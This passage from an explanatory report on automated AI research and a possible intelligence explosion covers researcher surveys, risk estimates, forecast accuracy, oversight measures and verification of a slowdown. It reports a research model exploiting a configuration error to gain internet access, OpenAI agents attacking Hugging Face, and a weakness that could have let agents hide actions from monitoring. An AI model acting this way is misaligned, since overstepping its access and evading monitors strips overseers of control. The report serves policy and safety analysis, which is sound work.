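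Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible but give no probability. They report that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing, by mid-2028, research projects that take people months. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) says they consider an explosion far from certain. Model-based estimates, such as Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of three years of progress in one, assume that AI has already taken over AI research, so they don't give the probability of an explosion by any particular year.

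### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Surveys seldom record the reasoning behind the numbers they collect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

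Seventeen described a similar path. AI first becomes very good at coding, which already makes it useful for AI research. It then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects on its own. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at that point, and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

Nearly all the researchers were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated research, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast it would be. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

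This divide has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers may know more, because they can use their employers' unreleased models and see how much of the work AI does. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join a company trying to build such AI, and once there they have careers and often shares that depend on the company's success. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

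Outsiders may soon know even less about what the best AI can do. Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it to themselves, four expected them to release it, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The main reasons for secrecy were that a release would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. The main reason for a release was that AI companies need revenue to keep their investors happy.

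Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", through personal contacts, and through a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who already took the idea seriously, as believers or critics, were therefore more likely to take part.

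### How likely a terrible outcome is

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the December 2024 round, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10%, but the 60% answer pulls the mean up to 18.4%. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives weight to the worried minority, which is sensible if they might know something the others don't. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

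These forecasts combine extinction with disempowerment and don't show how likely each is. They also cover every kind of AI advance, with or without an intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey, 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Individual researchers differ far more than the averages suggest. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent estimates, each with its own conditions:

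| Researcher | Probability of human extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050, and found a similar spread. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics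 professors at the same university gave 60–80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and others said too little is known to give a number.

Estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts, who judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A single severe cyberattack could cause a loss that large and still leave humans in charge.

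*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts survey question about extinction or disempowerment. The 10% figure matches the latest human median but isn't independent support for it, because language models learn from human writing, which includes discussion of these surveys.

### How much the forecasts are worth

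AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the estimates of risk would be too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust its methods are. Checks on the 2023 round found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but they can't fully rule out that people who answered held different opinions from people who didn't.

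A different bias may make the dates too late. The survey invites people who have published at six leading AI venues, but the top AI companies publish less and less there. These companies' researchers, who have seen the strongest models, are probably underrepresented. The answers were also almost two years old when they were published.

Recent short-term forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

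*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* supports the same conclusion. The researchers it surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Systems that now write most of the code at leading AI companies can presumably do both, well before 2028.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to show the opposite. Four of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026 had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

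The two records are compatible because the Ledger covers the most prominent predictions and gives no credit for near misses. It counts Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a failure. At Anthropic, his own company, the share had passed 80% by May 2026, so his prediction was early there but not absurd. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was simply wrong. He forecast the end of a profession, which depends on much more than how well AI reads scans.

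The people who were right about coding tests had a steady trend to extend, but forecasts of a takeover depend on how governments will respond and what a superintelligence will want, and nobody has a trend line for either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no settled forecasts of general AI to check anyone's accuracy against.

The steady shift towards earlier dates is also a warning sign about the forecasts. AI Impacts' median for high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If forecasters could have predicted that they would keep moving their dates earlier, they should have moved them already. thezvi makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's report, arguing that much of what it revealed was visible months before. But assuming that the dates will keep getting earlier would also be risky, since the AI Futures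 Project pushed its dates further into the future in 2025 before bringing them forward in 2026.

Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. People can test some of the steps towards disaster, such as whether AI keeps speeding up its own development or can make a dangerous virus without expert help, but they can't test the final probability in the same way. People will most likely still be alive in 2036 whether the chance of extinction within a decade is 10% or close to zero, so their survival would do little to show which estimate was right.

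## Could people notice an intelligence explosion and stop it in time?

To stop an intelligence explosion, people would have to notice it, decide what to do and act before AI became too capable to stop. If the takeoff lasted hours, they could only use measures they had already prepared. If it lasted years, they could pass new laws, though progress might be fastest near the end, leaving less time to respond.

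The table gives rough judgments of what each group could do in the time available.

| Who acts | Within hours | Within months | Within years | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Stop a training run or cut off AI agents' internet access | Repair its security and let outsiders check it | Change how it builds and supervises AI | Monitoring that raises the alarm, and staff with the authority to shut systems down |
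| A government | Order a shutdown, if the law already allows it | Investigate and issue emergency rules | Pass laws and train inspectors | Legal powers, technical staff and contacts at data centres |
| Several governments under a treaty | Warn each other | Agree on a short halt, if they have already drafted the terms | Negotiate a lasting agreement with inspections | A working hotline, shared definitions and ways to catch cheating |

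Companies can act fastest because they control the computers. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, after fixing the weaknesses it found and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

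But a company can't stop something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

Governments usually take longer. In October, President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). (His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) If AI research ran ten times as fast, those 120 days would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace.

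The growth calculation by Chan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much warning people might get. In it, the pace of progress doubles about nine months after AI takes over all AI research and reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. A government that noticed the doubling immediately would have seven to eight months before progress reached the tenfold pace. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to conclude that progress there had probably doubled. If a government waited for a similar assessment and then for a 120-day report, it would have about a month left.

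People would have even less time if research sped up sharply as soon as AI replaced the human researchers. But AI's share of the work is already rising, so governments can start preparing before research is fully automated.

### What the start would look like

An intelligence explosion might have no obvious starting point. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI research is unlikely to become automated in one recognisable event. Observers would have to watch for changes in several trends.

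| Sign | What would suggest an explosion | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | AI takes over nearly all the work, including the choice of what to investigate | AI could do most of the work while slow experiments still set the pace |
| Pace of efficiency gains | The computing power needed to reach a fixed test score halves in less and less time | Developers may have tuned their models to the test |
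| Generation time, the gap between one AI system and the better one it helps build | Each large improvement arrives sooner than the last | A company could release small upgrades more often |

The pace of efficiency gains is the most direct evidence because it measures the acceleration itself. If AI's share of the research rose from 26% to 90% but efficiency still doubled every 4.5 months, AI would be replacing researchers without speeding up progress. If the doubling time also fell to three months and then to two, an explosion would be a much better explanation, unless the company had bought far more chips.

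Most of this information is available only inside AI companies. They use new systems internally before releasing them, and don't have to release them at all. An outsider who sees a new model every six months can't tell whether the company built one better model in that time or three. Outsiders also can't see how much computing power went into failed experiments, or who came up with the ideas that worked.

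Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the details secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the intelligence explosion is one of the promises of the AI boom. A company might therefore exaggerate its acceleration to investors and play it down to regulators. Standard measurements that outsiders can check would make both harder.

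OpenAI has made a start by releasing data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, has changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls this an excellent sign. But better text prediction doesn't show how much of the improvement came from research done by AI.

### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to control the pace, and prepare society for the results. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, but they wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), so their proposals don't commit either company to anything.

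They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give officials and independent auditors standard measures of the share of research done by AI and the pace of progress. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI a larger role in their research, how people supervise that work, and what has gone wrong. Independent experts could test a system before the company starts using it internally, or work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. The strictest duties would apply to companies whose AI is best at AI research.

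To control the pace, governments could let a company continue only if it had adequate monitoring, or limit how much AI capabilities could rise in a given period. They could also work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs without shutting down the rest. Some tests could take place on networks with no internet connection. A limit on capability gains would control speed most directly, but it would need a reliable measure of capability, and the best models are already reaching the maximum score on some tests.

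Chan and colleagues also recommend using tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power to steer AI towards safety research and neglected diseases. Countries could share information about incidents, hold war games and make clear whether they would try to deter a rival from rapidly expanding its automated research. Warning a rival in this way might prevent a dangerous race, but it might also make the rival hide its work, or fear an attack and strike first.

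The last group of measures would help society cope if the explosion happened anyway. Governments would draw up emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. They would fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases and give citizens AI tools to detect unlawful government uses of AI. They might also use AI to make decisions faster, which would help officials keep up but make them more dependent on the technology they were trying to control.

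### What existed by December 2026

Several of these measures existed in some form by December 2026, but most were voluntary. The strongest was outside access to AI companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October the six received work laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how the models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

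These terms are better than those of METR's study of acceleration, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. But outsiders may need details of how the models are built to check how fast software is improving.

Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture's position conflicts with an earlier open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

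On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI deceives its developers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September.

This kind of access matters because the traditional test, shortly before a model's release, comes too late to catch problems that begin during development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such work, but an earlier pilot review at OpenAI also supports the argument. In that review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions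 from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

Giving evaluators access is not enough if nobody has to act on their findings. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or if companies ignore them when making decisions. During an intelligence explosion, a company might also be handling a huge number of warnings. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents of potentially problematic AI behaviour in September, though most had caused no known harm.

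In the White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord's controls are meant to detect dangers such as hacking and assistance with biological weapons, but they don't limit how fast a company can automate its research.

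At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, four months after signing, and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of AI models.

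California, New York and the European Union have also adopted rules for developers of advanced AI. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting requirements either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

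International measures were the least developed. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 17 November that neither country had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

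Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions (quoted in Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*). A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it wouldn't slow either country's research.

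### The case against slowing down

Some politicians want to go much further than voluntary checks. In late November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of something a thousand times smarter than them.

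A pause would delay benefits as well as dangers. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that a revolution in medicine is achievable soon but requires AI that is better at biology. He adds that companies also need capable AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems and studying how they reason.

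To illustrate with invented numbers how people might weigh a pause, suppose faster medical progress would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause would then mean 500,000 more deaths, or about 0.006% of the world's population. If the only goal is to minimize expected deaths among people now alive, the pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Counting economic losses would raise that threshold, while concern for future generations would lower it. For anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is several percent, the most important question is whether a pause would reduce it at all.

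Stopping might not work if rivals carried on. A careful company that stopped could lose its lead to a careless one, and a country could lose its lead to an enemy. Bessent argues that America's technological lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country, but a weaker one to a short pause or a rule that applies to everyone. OpenAI stopped for 11 days, much less than the lead of up to two months that AI Futures found between the top American companies. A national law could make all of those companies slow down together, but it wouldn't bind foreign rivals. An international agreement could, but Trump says the United States opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI.

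Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, fears that large companies will use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Clear criteria that apply to every company with sufficiently capable AI, and the right to challenge a decision in court, would reduce both risks. Having no rules would also leave room for abuse of power, because one company could gain an enormous advantage without anyone outside it having a say.

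Ball's main objection is that using AI to improve AI is ordinary. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. He doesn't think the risks of such "weak recursion" justify a ban. But he supports embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of worrying incidents, so he agrees with Chan and colleagues on more than the argument over bans might suggest.

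The comparison with iron is weakest where AI replaces the people doing the work. However good the iron became, people still had to design the next furnace. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work needed for the next one. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anything seen so far, and make the best systems considerably more dangerous. So even if humans kept control of AI research, as he wants, hospitals, courts and armies could still have far too little time to adapt to what it produced.

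### Checking that everyone has slowed down

An agreement to slow down would need some way to catch cheating, and how hard that is depends on what the agreement limits. Very large training runs need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A limit on AI doing AI research would be much harder to enforce because the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers.

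Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers. A cheater might need only 1% of that capacity to run 200,000, and inspectors could account for 99% of the company's tokens and still miss them. The hidden researchers would also need chips for their experiments, which would make them easier to find, but some useful experiments might be small.

A reliable system would probably need at least the following:

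- **A record of where advanced chips are and who uses them.** Location isn't enough, because a company can rent computing power abroad. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November partly to stop Chinese companies from doing this.
- **A way to identify research work without exposing trade secrets.** Inspectors need to know whether a data centre is training models or serving customers, but companies won't want them to see the models or the customers' data.
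- **Access to staff and records.** Some software improvements need little computing power, so inspectors could miss them by looking only at chips.
- **An agreed response to violations.** During an intelligence explosion, a cheater who went undetected for even a month could gain a large lead.

The inspectors would also have to report quickly. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October but didn't announce the restart until 23 October, which would be far too late during an intelligence explosion.
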